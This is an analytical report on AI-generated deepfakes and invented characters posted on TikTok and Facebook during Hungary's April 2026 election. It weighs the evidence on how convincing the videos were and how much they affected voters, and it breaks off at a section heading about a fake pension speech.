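# TikTok deepfakes in Hungary's 2026 election campaign and how convincing they were

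## The election, TikTok and what "convincing" can mean

In the months before Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026, anonymous TikTok accounts posted hundreds of AI-generated videos, whose pictures or sound came wholly or partly from a generative AI model. Most of them attacked the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, or praised the prime minister, Viktor Orbán. Some were deepfakes, which show real people saying or doing things they never said or did. Others used invented characters, such as newsreaders and ordinary voters. Orbán lost the election heavily. It is hard to establish how many viewers believed the videos, or whether believing them affected how people voted.

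### The parties and the result

Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed since 2010 with the small Christian Democratic People's Party (KDNP). For most of that time they held two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), the report of the Council of Europe's parliamentary observers, describes how Fidesz used that power to rewrite the electoral system and choose who held office at the constitutional court, the prosecution service and the media regulator. Elections stayed competitive, but the governing party entered each one with large advantages in money, media and rules.

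Magyar, the former husband of a Fidesz minister, was a little-known Fidesz insider until the spring of 2024, when he launched a movement against the government. Within months his party, Tisza, had caught up with Fidesz in the polls (Szelényi, 2026, *New Tricks and AI Tools in Hungary's High-Stakes Election*). Tisza campaigned on corruption, prices and run-down public services. Fidesz campaigned on the war in Ukraine, claiming that a Tisza government would take orders from Brussels and Kyiv, send Hungarian money to Ukraine and drag Hungary into the fighting. Many of the AI-generated videos depicted these claims.

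Most polls in March had Tisza well ahead, though the margin varied. The 21 Research Centre put Tisza on 56% and Fidesz on 37% among decided voters, with 26% of all respondents undecided, according to Reuters' *Hungary election polls show opposition Tisza widening lead over Orban's Fidesz* (2026). Republikon (2026), a Budapest institute, found a narrower lead of 49% to 40%. Gizińska (2026), in *Hungary Election*, a briefing from the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, cited two further polls. The respected pollster Medián had Tisza leading by 58% to 35%, while Nézőpont, which has links to the government, had Fidesz leading by 46% to 40%. Three days before the vote, Gizińska still called the outcome uncertain and gave Tisza a "medium-low" chance of winning the two-thirds majority it needed to dismantle what Fidesz had built.

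Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026) reports that Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats and Fidesz 52. Early reports gave Tisza 138 because officials had not yet counted the postal, embassy and transferred votes. Turnout reached a record 79.56%, and Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) puts the vote shares at 53.2% for Tisza and 38.6% for Fidesz. Some 2.4 million people voted for Fidesz. Tisza's share of the seats was larger than its share of the votes because 106 seats go to whoever comes first in a single constituency and the rules for the rest favour the largest party. The vote shares are therefore a better starting point for assessing how the videos affected voters.

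### How a stranger's video reaches a viewer

TikTok opens on the For You feed, a stream of videos that a recommendation system picks for each user. According to TikTok (2023), the choice depends on the videos a person likes, shares or comments on, the captions, sounds and hashtags of each clip, and, with less weight, settings such as language and country. Watching all of a longer video is a strong signal of interest. An account's follower count and earlier hits are not direct factors. The system also includes videos unlike those a user usually watches, partly to find out what else that user might like. A week-old account can therefore reach thousands of strangers if its first viewers keep watching. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, note that most views on the app come through this feed, which shows posts to people who do not follow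 their creator. These viewers did not search for the clip and usually know nothing about whoever posted it.

By early 2026, even an anonymous account with no budget could afford to make such a clip. Text-to-video tools turn a written description of a scene into a short film, and voice tools read out a script, some of them imitating a particular person. *Fidesz and AI*, an August 2025 article from the Hungarian news site Telex, had already reported that anyone could experiment with image and video generators "for free or for next to nothing". Making a clip more convincing still took much more effort. In Telex's made-up example, one unit of effort yields a fake that fools a tenth of the population, while fooling a quarter takes a hundred times as much, so a sensible propagandist makes many low-effort fakes. TikTok's feed adds to the advantage of making many clips, since each upload gets its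 own chance with a new set of viewers.

### AI video before the official campaign

The official campaign began on 21 February 2026, but the parties had been campaigning since the middle of 2025, and AI-generated videos had been part of the campaign from the start. According to Telex, Fidesz and its allies had used AI images occasionally since 2023 and sharply increased their output in the spring of 2025. Much of what followed was mockery that nobody could mistake for news footage. Magyar appeared as Barbie's companion Ken, or sailing down a river in a plastic bathtub with the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Other clips were grim. In one, posted in a Facebook group that Orbán had founded, Ukrainian soldiers drag a man away from his family and beat him to death.

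The bathtub video came from the National Resistance Movement (NEM), a campaign group that supports Fidesz. AFP's *AI content proliferates in Hungary ahead of next year's elections* found from public Facebook and YouTube data that NEM spent more than €1.5 million promoting its posts on the two platforms between 15 June and mid-October 2025, more than any other political organisation in the European Union. Most of its AI-generated videos had no AI label. Some showed invented people raging at policies the group attributed to Magyar, and a few were deepfakes of Magyar himself. Politicians from other parties also used AI, but *The Endgame for Hungary*, a pre-election briefing by the independent fact-checking site Lakmusz, found no similar volume of such content from the opposition parties.

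Then the two largest sellers of online advertising, Google and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), stopped selling political adverts in the EU. A new EU regulation, in force from 10 October 2025, requires such adverts to name their sponsor and limits how advertisers may target them, and both companies judged the rules unworkable. Google added the restriction to its rules in its *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)*. Meta followed on 6 October, and its *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) states that politicians and their supporters could still post whatever political material they liked, as long as they did not pay to spread it.

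The ban did not stop all political advertising. Lakmusz calculated that NEM alone spent at least 24 million forints (about €62,000) on political adverts on Meta's platforms in the month after the ban took effect. But overall spending fell, and campaigns came to depend mainly on unpaid posts, according to the *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) from ODIHR, the election-observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. To reach people without adverts, Fidesz posted often and recruited supporters into online groups, the Fight Club and the Digital Civic Circles, asking them to comment, react and share. Hispán cites monitoring of almost 900 political accounts in which Fidesz politicians posted far more than Tisza's candidates but drew fewer reactions, with the Fidesz side especially active on TikTok. Facebook remained by far the most popular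 platform in the country, but TikTok's audience was growing, and networks of anonymous accounts, some of which the company removed, posted AI-generated videos there in bulk.

### Four meanings of "convincing"

László Palkovics, the government's commissioner for artificial intelligence, answered complaints about the Fidesz videos by saying that everyone could see they were AI-generated. Telex thought this plainly untrue and pointed to the comments under the videos. Lakmusz, however, judged most of the government side's AI content fairly easy to recognise, so it did not fact-check clips such as the one in which the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, telephones Magyar and orders him, in Hungarian, to send money to Ukraine. All three were discussing whether people could spot the fakes, but a video can also convince in other ways.

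A viewer takes a video as real when they believe, at least for a time, that it is authentic footage. In October 2025 Balázs Orbán, the campaign director of Fidesz and no relation of the prime minister, posted a lifelike deepfake in which Magyar set out pension plans he had never announced. Anyone who thought Magyar had said this took the video as real.

A deepfake can also leave viewers in doubt without convincing them that it is real. In one NEM video, Magyar and the Tisza politician Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi break into a young couple's home and force the man into the army. The scene is obviously artificial, but it includes a genuine recording of Ruszin-Szendi, cut so that he seems to call for the return of conscription when his full sentence said the opposite. A viewer can dismiss the break-in as fake and still not know whether to believe the quotation. A survey that asked only whether the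 video was real or fake would miss that doubt.

Persuasion, a change in what someone believes or feels about a party, does not require deception. In the summer of 2025 the leader of the Fidesz group in parliament posted a fake video of Magyar laughing as he cut through the fence on Hungary's southern border. Telex argued that the clip served its makers even when viewers knew it was fake, as long as they came away feeling that Magyar would do something like that. Experts cited by Lakmusz also warn that such content can stir strong emotions in people who know it isn't real, and Hispán doubts that an AI label removes the effect when the post presents the scene as proof of what the opposition is planning. The argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for anyone who wants to call the videos dangerous, because evidence that nobody was fooled cannot refute it. Testing it would require comparing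 what people thought of Magyar before and after watching, or comparing viewers with similar people who had not watched.

Changing a vote is the most demanding of the four. If someone among the 26% who were undecided in late March watches a clip of Hungarian soldiers coming home in coffins and, because of it, votes for Fidesz instead of staying at home, the clip has gained the party one vote. A lifelong Fidesz supporter who believes every frame of the same clip would have voted for the party anyway. In Telex's view, Fidesz was aiming at supporters of that kind, many of them pensioners. The foreign-policy analyst Botond Feledy told Lakmusz that there is much less evidence that Russian disinformation can steer people's votes on election day than that it divides societies over the years.

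### Why view counts do not settle the matter

TikTok displays a view count for each video, often the only audience figure available to outsiders. A view is one counted play, so a clip with 500,000 views would have reached only 100,000 people if the average viewer played it five times. Even if all of them were Hungarian adults, which the count does not show, they would equal just over 1% of Hungary's 8.1 million registered voters. The count also does not distinguish people who sought the video out from people TikTok showed it to. Ibrahim and Girmay, who tracked the play counts of 2,753 political videos hour by hour, point out that the figure reflects both the algorithm's choices and the audience's behaviour, and that only TikTok's internal logs could separate the two.

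Some views may not come from real people. In the autumn of 2025, researchers at a NATO centre in Riga spent about €252 on more than 100,000 units of fake engagement across seven platforms, including TikTok, and four weeks later most of the platforms had left the bulk of it in place, according to PPC Land's *cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*. This doesn't establish whether anyone did the same for the Hungarian videos, but anyone could afford to. Paid promotion also inflates view counts, though openly. NEM's adverts brought its AI-generated videos tens of millions of views on Facebook, a total that reflects the group's budget at least as much as the public's interest.

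Even a perfect count of views by real Hungarian voters would show only that a video had played. It would count someone who believed the video the same as someone who was unsure or someone who sent it to friends as a joke. Joking about the videos was common enough. *100 Days After Hungary's Parliamentary Election* (2026), a review by the pro-democracy group D-Hub, describes how Magyar's own campaign used some of the AI propaganda attacking him as material for its posts. Finding out what viewers believed requires asking them or watching people react to the videos in their feeds.

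## The fake Jake Paul video and a Polish strategist's three-day test

Hunywood, one of the anonymous TikTok accounts attacking Magyar, specialised in American celebrities. In *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary's Orbán*, an investigation for the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, Lee and Roache (2026) counted 13 deepfakes on the account in which the actors Johnny Depp and Leonardo DiCaprio or the boxer and influencer Jake Paul disparaged Magyar. In one, Depp sits in a restaurant and says that electricity used to be cheap there and that this will change if Magyar comes to power. There is no public record of any of the three men commenting on the election, and their representatives did not reply to NewsGuard.

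By 17 March the 13 videos had a total of 105,000 views, or about 8,000 each. The Depp clip got 13,000 in two days. Hunywood belonged to a network of 34 accounts whose videos had drawn about 10 million views, so the 13 videos accounted for roughly 1% of the total.

Hunywood's videos carried AI labels, unlike the network's fake news reports. Viewers who missed the label still had reason to wonder why a Hollywood actor was talking about Hungarian energy prices. But the faces were familiar to Hungarians. Depp's and DiCaprio's films are widely shown in the country's cinemas and on television, Depp directed a film shot partly in Budapest, and major Hungarian media regularly cover Paul. A famous face may make people stop scrolling even if they know at once that the clip is fake.

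Paul was an odd choice for a video meant to deceive. In October 2025 he approved an AI double of himself, and Complex's *Jake Paul Turned Himself Into an AI Cameo* (2025) describes the many clips that followed on TikTok, including one of him robbing a cosmetics shop in a sequined dress. There is no evidence that the Hungarian clips used the same double, but anyone who had seen the earlier ones had good reason to distrust a new video of Paul.

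That suspicion did not always come at once. Her Campus' *WTF Is Going On With These AI Jake Paul Videos?* opens with its writer doing a double-take at a clip in which Paul appeared to come out as gay, because the lighting, voice and face all seemed right. Then more fake Pauls filled the writer's feed. Someone who saw only the first clip might never have learned that it was fake.

A fake Paul also appears in a video of elderly Fidesz voters singing to Orbán. No detailed description of the clip was available, so it is unclear who posted it, whether it carried an AI label and how far it spread. It may have come from a source other than Hunywood. Two days before the election, Lakmusz's *A very busy week with political ads worth 2 million forints* described a network of roughly 80 TikTok and Facebook pages spreading the ruling party's messages, with about 3,000 videos.

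### What a test on oneself can show

In April 2026 the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna published a Polish political strategist's account of a three-day test on herself. The article's text was not available, so this report does not include her method or findings.

One well-documented case of a fake fooling a professional who is looking for fakes is enough to show that it can fool other people too. Working out how often this happens is much harder. Someone hunting for fakes studies clips that an ordinary viewer would half-watch, so she should catch more fakes than that viewer. She may also mistake genuine footage for a fake and, unless she checks it, count it as one she spotted.

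Her feed won't be typical either. If she lingers on suspicious clips, TikTok may show her more of them. A tester in Poland may also get a different mix from a pensioner in Debrecen. Three days of scrolling can show what TikTok is capable of recommending, but not what share of Hungarian voters' feeds was fake.

Language also affects what she can detect. In October 2025 Balázs Orbán, the Fidesz campaign director, posted an AI-generated video of a Tisza activist sending people from the party's own booth to Fidesz's. According to Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025), its quality was misleadingly high and mostly the sound gave it away. A tester who doesn't speak Hungarian may hear nothing wrong. She could still look for the visual signs Telex lists, such as inaccurate mouth movements, objects sliding over each other and garbled lettering, but a video may not contain them.

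She may also lack the local knowledge to judge whether a statement is plausible. In *The First Post-Reality Political Campaign*, Applebaum (2026) lists what someone flicking through pro-government Hungarian accounts might see: Zelensky on a golden toilet counting his money, a SpongeBob lookalike talking about taking cocaine with Magyar, and Magyar himself, apparently content to hand Hungarian factories to foreigners as long as he runs the country. Anyone can see that the golden toilet is fake, but however realistic the video looks, someone who follows Hungarian politics is better placed to doubt the words about the factories.

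The most serious difficulty is that a tester cannot count the fakes she never discovers. In an invented example, she watches 200 videos, 40 of them fake. She spots 34 of the fakes and takes the other six as real, then later learns that one of those six was fake. She was fooled by 6 of the 40 fakes, or 15%. But she still believes the other five are genuine, so she would report being fooled by 1 in 35, just under 3%.

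The error grows as fakes become more convincing. Suppose instead that she spots only 20 of the 40 and again learns later of just one she missed. She would report being fooled by 1 in 21, or about 5%, when half the fakes had fooled her. She would also think her feed contained 21 fakes rather than 40, and might well conclude that the problem was smaller than people feared.

To correct the count, she would have to record everything the feed showed her and have someone else establish where each clip came from. Detection software can help with that, though it also makes mistakes. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing clips they already know to be real or fake and asking people to tell them apart. But being asked makes participants more suspicious than most people are when scrolling through TikTok. Surveys that ask people whether an AI-generated video has ever fooled them also miss any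 video the respondents still believe is real.

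## Fake newsreaders and invented ordinary people

BrüsszelÜzem ("Brussels Operation"), another account in the network of 34 that Lee and Roache investigated for NewsGuard, posted six fake news reports about Magyar's supposed anger problems. An AI-generated newsreader presented all six, often alongside invented experts. Viewers can check a fake Johnny Depp against what the real one has said about Hungary, but an invented newsreader has no real counterpart. By 16 March 2026 the six reports had 385,000 views and 5,400 likes.

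The reports averaged about 64,000 views each, eight times the average for Hunywood's celebrity clips. Even if every view had come from a different registered voter, they would have reached just under 5% of the electorate. They received only about one like for every 71 views.

### Real footage in a false report

In one report the newsreader announces "extraordinary news", says Magyar has "shown his true face" and warns that some viewers may find the footage disturbing. The report then shows short, genuine clips of Magyar at press events, where he seems irritated by technical problems. A behavioural scientist called Dr Zoltán Ferenczi says by telephone that such behaviour is often a sign of suppressed aggression, which can frequently turn physical. Lee and Roache thought Magyar looked somewhat annoyed in the clips, and they found no evidence that a behavioural scientist called Zoltán Ferenczi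 exists.

Those clips are the only part of BrüsszelÜzem's report that would pass any test for AI. A wary viewer who studies Magyar's face and voice will rightly conclude that the footage is real, and may then trust the rest, including the invented people who describe him. Because it used these people, BrüsszelÜzem did not need to rearrange Magyar's words. Misdescribing real footage was already common in the campaign. Lakmusz considered the manipulative editing and presentation of videos the most important technique of the governing party and its allies. In February the foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, joined two sentences from different parts of a speech by NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, so that NATO seemed about to send forces to Ukraine, when Rutte had been talking about a peacekeeping mission after a peace agreement.

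Viewers hear the description and a warning about disturbing scenes before they see the clips, so they are already looking for aggression when a man frowns at faulty equipment. Ferenczi then bases a forecast on the frown. His use of "often" and "can" makes him sound like a cautious scientist, and it also makes the forecast almost impossible to disprove. Doubters also have little to look up, because he describes no specific incident, such as Magyar hitting a technician, that they could check against news reports.

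The news format adds authority. *AI-alapú manipuláció* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Budapest research institute Political Capital, cites research suggesting that false information is more persuasive when it reaches several senses at once, especially if the source seems credible. Using a newsreader or a man with a doctorate is an easy way to seem credible. The Russian operation known as Matryoshka used a real company's name instead. On 17 March a video report with Microsoft's logo appeared on X, claiming that Ukrainian hackers were attacking Hungarian government websites, airports and banks. NewsGuard checked what Microsoft had published and found no such report, but an invented news programme cannot be checked this way because it has no real counterpart.

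BrüsszelÜzem's reports also had no AI label. Even a viewer who spotted the artificial newsreader might have accepted the diagnosis, because the footage of an annoyed Magyar was real.

The diagnosis was already familiar by then. In October 2025 the Fidesz parliamentary group posted footage from Magyar's national tour, altered with AI so that he appeared to smash a cardboard figure of Orbán on stage. According to Demény and colleagues, it had 239,000 plays on Facebook. Four days later NEM, the pro-Fidesz campaign group, published a video of Magyar muttering incoherently in a straitjacket in a psychiatric cell. Paid adverts helped it reach 7.4 million plays, about 19 times the combined total for BrüsszelÜzem's six reports. Hardly anyone would mistake the cell video for news footage, whereas the fake reports presented the same insult as if it were a finding.

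### What gave the newsreader away

Lee and Roache noticed that the newsreader's face stayed still during speech and that the eyes blinked rapidly and unnaturally. The setting helps to hide such signs because real newsreaders sit fairly still and look straight at the camera, so stiffness that would stand out in a football fan can look professional. Putting the expert on the telephone may have saved the maker from having to animate another face.

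Viewers could also notice clues without spotting visual faults. The newsreader called Magyar "Péti", a pet form of his first name, which is odd in a serious bulletin. The clip was introduced as containing disturbing scenes but showed none. Searching for Ferenczi could also raise doubts, because a working behavioural scientist normally leaves some trace, such as a university page, a publication or an earlier interview. But few people will leave TikTok to look up a name from a clip they are about to swipe past.

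Not every viewer would notice the gap between the newsreader's warning and the clips. Demény and colleagues describe how people facing more information than they can handle make quick judgements, guided by their existing beliefs, party loyalties and the reactions of others. A Tisza supporter may see Magyar annoyed by a technical fault, while someone who already thinks he is unstable may see what the newsreader warned about.

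### What a score of 100 percent means

NewsGuard also analysed all six videos with Hive, an AI-detection tool, which classified the newsreader and the supposed experts as AI-generated with "100 percent certainty". Caution is needed in treating that figure as proof.

Detection tools such as Hive are AI models trained on many genuine and generated examples. They score new material by how strongly it resembles the generated ones. A score of 100 percent is the top of that scale, perhaps after rounding, and does not show how often the tool is right. Measuring that would require collecting many clips of known origin that had scored 100 percent and counting how many were genuine. Lee and Roache give no such error rate for Hive.

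The share of a detector's alarms that are false also depends on how many of the clips it checks are fake. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine clips. In 1,000 clips from an ordinary feed, 20 of them fake, it would flag 19 fakes and about 10 genuine clips, so roughly a third of its alarms would be false. In 1,000 clips from suspicious anonymous accounts, half of them fake, it would flag 475 fakes and 5 genuine clips, so only about 1% of its alarms would be false.

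BrüsszelÜzem is one of the suspicious accounts, so a false alarm is unlikely. But the six top scores are weaker confirmation than they seem, because the reports had the same format and probably came from the same software, so the tool could have made the same error on all six. The blinking, the stiff face and the untraceable expert are separate evidence, and together with the scores they leave little doubt that the newsreader was artificial.

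The result covered the newsreader and the experts, so it does not show that each whole video was synthetic. A detector cannot show whether Magyar is aggressive, whether a caption describes a clip fairly, or how convincing a video is to people. Software may detect statistical patterns that people cannot see, so a video could score 100 percent and still convince every viewer.

### Seventeen channels and their characters

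In the same week as NewsGuard's investigation, *The Matryoshka's operation has been activated*, one of Lakmusz's weekly campaign digests, described 17 TikTok channels, all launched in March, on which AI-generated characters delivered pro-government and anti-Tisza messages. The characters included a young girl, an elderly professor, a football fan, a fake Péter Magyar injected with "truth serum", and Miklós Zrínyi. Two national heroes share Zrínyi's name, the commander who died defending Szigetvár against the Ottomans in 1566 and his great-grandson, a general and poet.

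All 17 channels were active when Lakmusz began monitoring them on 17 March, and six had disappeared by the time it published its article. It called the channels "high-reach" in the text and "fringe" in the headline, and both words are defensible. Lakmusz estimated that the content had reached tens of thousands of people, which is a lot for channels less than three weeks old, but even 99,000 people would be only about 1.2% of registered voters.

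The network NewsGuard identified also used animals, vegetables, teddy bears, toddlers and cartoon figures to speak against Magyar or Zelensky. One way to sort all these characters is by what a viewer would have to believe to take them as real.

| Character | Found by | What a viewer would have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Newsreader | Lee and Roache | A news programme employs this person |
| "Dr Zoltán Ferenczi" | Lee and Roache | A behavioural scientist of this name exists |
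| Elderly professor | Lakmusz | A real academic is speaking |
| Football fan, young girl | Lakmusz | A real supporter or girl is giving an opinion |
| Magyar on "truth serum" | Lakmusz | Someone drugged Magyar and filmed him |
| Miklós Zrínyi | Lakmusz | A man dead for centuries has views on Tisza |
| Toddlers | Lee and Roache | A small child follows Hungarian politics |
| Animals, vegetables, teddy bears | Lee and Roache | They can talk |

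Viewers wouldn't have to believe anything unusual to accept the characters in the first four rows. Lakmusz describes the characters but doesn't quote their scripts, so the table sorts them by who they were supposed to be. Some may have looked too crude to fool anyone.

### People who could exist

A false claim about Magyar can prompt a fact-check. A video of an invented football fan saying he doesn't trust Tisza offers much less to check, because only the fan is false and plenty of real fans would agree with him. A viewer who thinks the fan is real gets a mistaken idea of who opposes Magyar and how many people do, even without hearing anything untrue about Magyar himself. The professor can have a similar effect for people who care about education, and the girl for people who worry about the next generation.

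A network of invented characters can add dozens of imaginary opponents. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026) describes an American example. In three TikTok videos, a blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court each tell the viewer, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." The captions are identical, including the awkward grammar. Anyone who sees all three videos will know that something is wrong, but a feed may show a person only one of them, and one alone gives little cause for suspicion. The Hungarian characters had the same advantage. It took someone collecting the channels to notice that they had all started in the same month with the same message.

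Invented supporters appeared on Facebook before they appeared on TikTok in large numbers. In *Young attractive fans of football Orbán and relationship drama* (2025), Lakmusz investigated what it considered the most sophisticated pro-Fidesz network of fake Facebook profiles. Some of them had joined an unofficial group for admirers of Orbán's Fight Club, which had nearly 25,000 followers. Its real members included a member of parliament, a member of the European Parliament and analysts from the pro-government Nézőpont Institute. A fake profile in such a group looks more trustworthy than a stranger in a feed because the other members seem to accept it. TikTok's invented people usually had only a few seconds to convince viewers who had never seen them before.

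An AI-generated face also makes an invented person harder to expose than a stolen photograph does, because there is no original for a fact-checker to find. One fake profile that used a stolen photograph was "Károly", which Lakmusz came across on Facebook in the last week of the campaign. The profile looked like an ordinary content creator's and shared misleading AI-generated videos about Tisza's energy policy. It spent more than 2 million forints on over 30 adverts, which reached more than 7 million users. The profile picture turned out to show a young Russian businessman.

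Tools that look for copies of famous people have the same problem. TikTok introduced one in November 2026 to identify deepfakes of public figures, according to Euronews' *TikTok új deepfake-azonosító eszközzel védi közszereplőket a dezinformációtól* (2026). It might protect Magyar or Depp, but it may not detect the elderly professor, who is not a copy of a real person.

An AI label would hurt the credibility of invented voters more than that of other characters, because their opinions carry little weight once viewers know they aren't real people. In the network of roughly 80 pages that Lakmusz described just before the election, some video descriptions included an AI warning, but viewers could listen to a whole speech without reading the description.

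Comments might show whether viewers believed in the characters, but Lee and Roache quote none, and neither does Lakmusz in its digest. Comments would be weak evidence anyway. *CIB Analysis*, by FACT, a hub of the European Digital Media Observatory, describes signs of automation in the large numbers of near-identical political comments posted during the campaign, so approving replies to a fake professor's video could also be artificial.

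### Talking animals and truth serum

Nobody would mistake a talking vegetable for something real, but it can hold attention, make a politician look ridiculous, and repeat a slogan to people who would swipe past a party broadcast. Zrínyi also suits a campaign that accused Magyar of taking orders from Brussels and Kyiv, because he is a hero who fought a foreign empire. Viewers can enjoy that association without believing they are watching the real Zrínyi.

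The "truth serum" video of Magyar is harder to classify because it puts a deepfake inside an implausible story. Magyar is injected with the serum, and his lines are presented as what he would admit if he could not lie. Viewers who follow the joke may still believe this is what he would admit. Those who miss the set-up, or who see a copy with the opening cut off, see him apparently making a confession.

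NewsGuard also found an account called "What if" (@mi.lenne.ha) that showed an imaginary Hungary under a Tisza government. In one video, the LGBT+ flag hangs beside the national flag and drag queens teach in schools. The account's name makes clear that the scenes are imaginary, so the video could persuade viewers even if they knew it wasn't real.

Videos that were obviously fantasy could still reach a large audience. The most-played video in Demény and colleagues' survey of the campaign was a cartoon fairy tale that NEM published on Facebook in October 2025. It had 28 million plays, more than three for every registered voter. They think its style probably helped, but they are more confident that advertising did. NEM promoted it in six adverts that each reached between 600,000 and a million users. There is no record of a similar budget for the TikTok characters, so the fairy tale's success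 is little evidence of how far a talking teddy bear would spread without advertising.

A single constituency near Budapest, with about 76,000 registered voters, offers a closer comparison. *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) studied four anonymous Facebook pages that aimed AI-generated adverts at it. One page, Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures"), used cartoon-style videos, and the other three used photorealistic ones. The top cartoon advert reached 158,687 accounts, while the top adverts on the photorealistic pages reached 115,283, 97,904 and 25,920. Differences in spending, or in how long each advert ran before Meta stopped it, could explain this order, so the figures do not prove that cartoons work better. Still, a video did not need to look real to reach a large local audience, though the highest figure is about twice the number of registered voters and must include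 many people who could not vote there.

Kutyakalandok also deceived people about who was behind it, even though viewers could see at once that its videos were cartoons. They promoted the local candidate of the Two-Tailed Dog Party, a small opposition party, and attacked Tisza's candidate, claiming for example that Tisza only barks while the dog actually bites. The party denied any connection with the page. Voltsichina and colleagues think the most likely aim was to split the opposition vote and help the Fidesz candidate, who lost to Tisza's candidate anyway.

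## The most realistic videos: an execution, street interviews and a false pension speech

The best-documented realistic AI-generated videos of the campaign appeared on Facebook, mostly posted by people and organizations under their own names. Fidesz posted one of a soldier's execution, an opposition news outlet invented a set of street interviews, and Orbán's campaign director posted a fake speech by Magyar about pensions. Researchers and reporters mention no copies on TikTok. Copies may exist there, since anyone can save and re-upload a video, but the known play counts come only from Facebook. The videos are still a useful comparison for the anonymous TikTok clips because they show how lifelike campaign material could be when made with care.

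### The execution film

On 18 February 2026 the Budapest branch of Fidesz posted a 33-second film on its Facebook page. A little girl weeps at a window and asks her mother when her father will come home. Her mother answers in a trembling voice that he will be home soon. The film cuts to a rainy battlefield, where the father kneels blindfolded in Hungarian uniform and someone shoots him in the head. A narrator urges viewers not to let others decide their families' fate, gives the election date and calls Fidesz the safe choice. The party's main page posted the film a day later. By 10 March the Budapest post had 700,000 plays and the national one had 818,000, according to *Synthetic Influence*, the English edition of a study by Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026).

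The film dates from 18 February, although Lakmusz put it in January in its pre-election briefing, and Lakmusz's *A mysterious page that flooded Facebook with ads* (2026) gives the date as 18 January. Reuters' *Hungary opposition condemns Fidesz election video with fictitious execution scene* (2026) covered Magyar's protest on Thursday 19 February, and the Lakmusz article calls the film Fidesz's latest war video. "January" is probably a slip, since Lakmusz has the right day of the month.

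Fidesz made its case against Magyar in the text it posted with the film. As Demény and colleagues reconstruct it, Fidesz claimed that Magyar had a deal with Manfred Weber, the German politician who leads the European People's Party, the centre-right alliance to which Tisza belongs. It also claimed that Brussels was preparing to escalate the war and wanted to send soldiers. Because Magyar could not say no to the EU, the party argued, he would send Hungarians to Ukraine to fight and die if Tisza won. Fidesz said it would prevent this and was therefore the safe choice.

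The film shows only the last step of that argument, the deaths. It gives no evidence about whether Magyar had made a deal with Weber or whether he could refuse a request from Brussels. Tisza had said it would send neither weapons nor troops to Ukraine. But a viewer who has just watched a child lose her father may not examine the earlier steps.

Demény and colleagues call the film fully realistic, while Lakmusz thought it quite clearly recognisable as AI, even without a label, and decided not to fact-check it. They may have been judging different things. The soldier and the girl can look like real people even though the film is plainly a drama, with a narrator, a party slogan and a camera present at both the family's window and the execution. Viewers who didn't notice the AI would more likely have thought that Fidesz had hired actors than that the execution had happened.

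Reuters confirmed that the makers had used Google's AI models. Magyar called the film "soulless manipulation", and Daily News Hungary's *Orbán's Fidesz under fire over sickening AI campaign video* reports that he demanded its removal and an apology. Orbán's chief of staff, Gergely Gulyás, replied that the war killed or seriously injured more than a thousand people a day and that the film showed "the reality of the war". He did not deny that the film used AI. His defence was true of the war in general, but it did not address the disputed claim that a Tisza government would send Hungarians to fight in it.

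Many Fidesz voters already believed that Tisza would lead Hungary into the war. In a survey that the 21 Research Centre published on 19 February, 57% of Fidesz voters expected this, compared with 23% of all voters and statistically zero among Tisza's supporters. The survey came out one day after the film, so it provides almost no evidence of the film's effect. It suggests that a large audience was ready to accept the film's premise, while another rejected it completely.

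That audience had also had time to get used to such scenes, because an anonymous Facebook page called Not our war had been posting AI-generated war videos since 3 January. In one, a bridegroom puts on his wedding ring and is then shown setting off a hand grenade at the front. In another, a boy leaves school, is conscripted and dies in a drone attack, and the white roses from his graduation reappear on his grave. Lakmusz counted 793,500 plays for the page's 15 videos by 20 February, though the page had only 338 followers. It had bought 132 adverts, and Meta removed 18 of them, all for violence rather than for breaking its ban on political advertising. The page named no party, but one of its videos showed a blindfolded person being shot, much as in the Fidesz film.

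### Six interviews that never took place

Ellenszél, a news outlet linked to the opposition Democratic Coalition, used AI to depict a much more ordinary scene, the street interview. Between 4 and 7 February, its Facebook page published six short videos in which an interviewer asks Hungarians living abroad whether they will vote in the election. They say they will vote for Orbán or Fidesz, and each exchange ends in mocking laughter. By 10 March, the videos had between 141,000 and 330,000 views each, according to Demény and colleagues, which puts the total between 1 million and 1.8 million.

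The Democratic Coalition was campaigning to take the vote away from Hungarian citizens living abroad, and it advertised on billboards that no other party would. Lakmusz's *Fearmongering with AI-generated videos, manipulated speeches and Péter Magyar's Trump moment* describes the interviews as part of that campaign. Nobody in the interviews argues for the policy, but the speakers' laughter makes them seem to enjoy choosing a government for a country they don't live in. Demény and colleagues thought this could stir up resentment among opposition voters at home.

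The street interviews were probably easier to mistake for real footage than the execution film, even though far less happens in them. Real street interviews are short and feature strangers, so viewers have no familiar face or voice to check against. The speakers' statements are also believable, because plenty of Hungarians abroad do support Fidesz. A viewer who was fooled would be right about how some people vote but would falsely remember seeing them gloat about it.

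Demény and colleagues describe the six videos as highly realistic, but they knew the videos were AI-generated. No published study has tested what ordinary viewers thought of them. Neither the researchers nor Lakmusz reports whether the videos had AI labels.

Of these videos, the interviews are most like those of the invented football fan and elderly professor on TikTok, because they also used people who don't exist to suggest what a whole group thinks. Even the least-watched interview had more than twice the average audience of BrüsszelÜzem's fake news reports on TikTok. The interviews also show that Orbán's side was not alone in using the technique, although Demény and colleagues found no other significant user of AI-generated videos among the opposition parties.

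### What the false Magyar said about pensions

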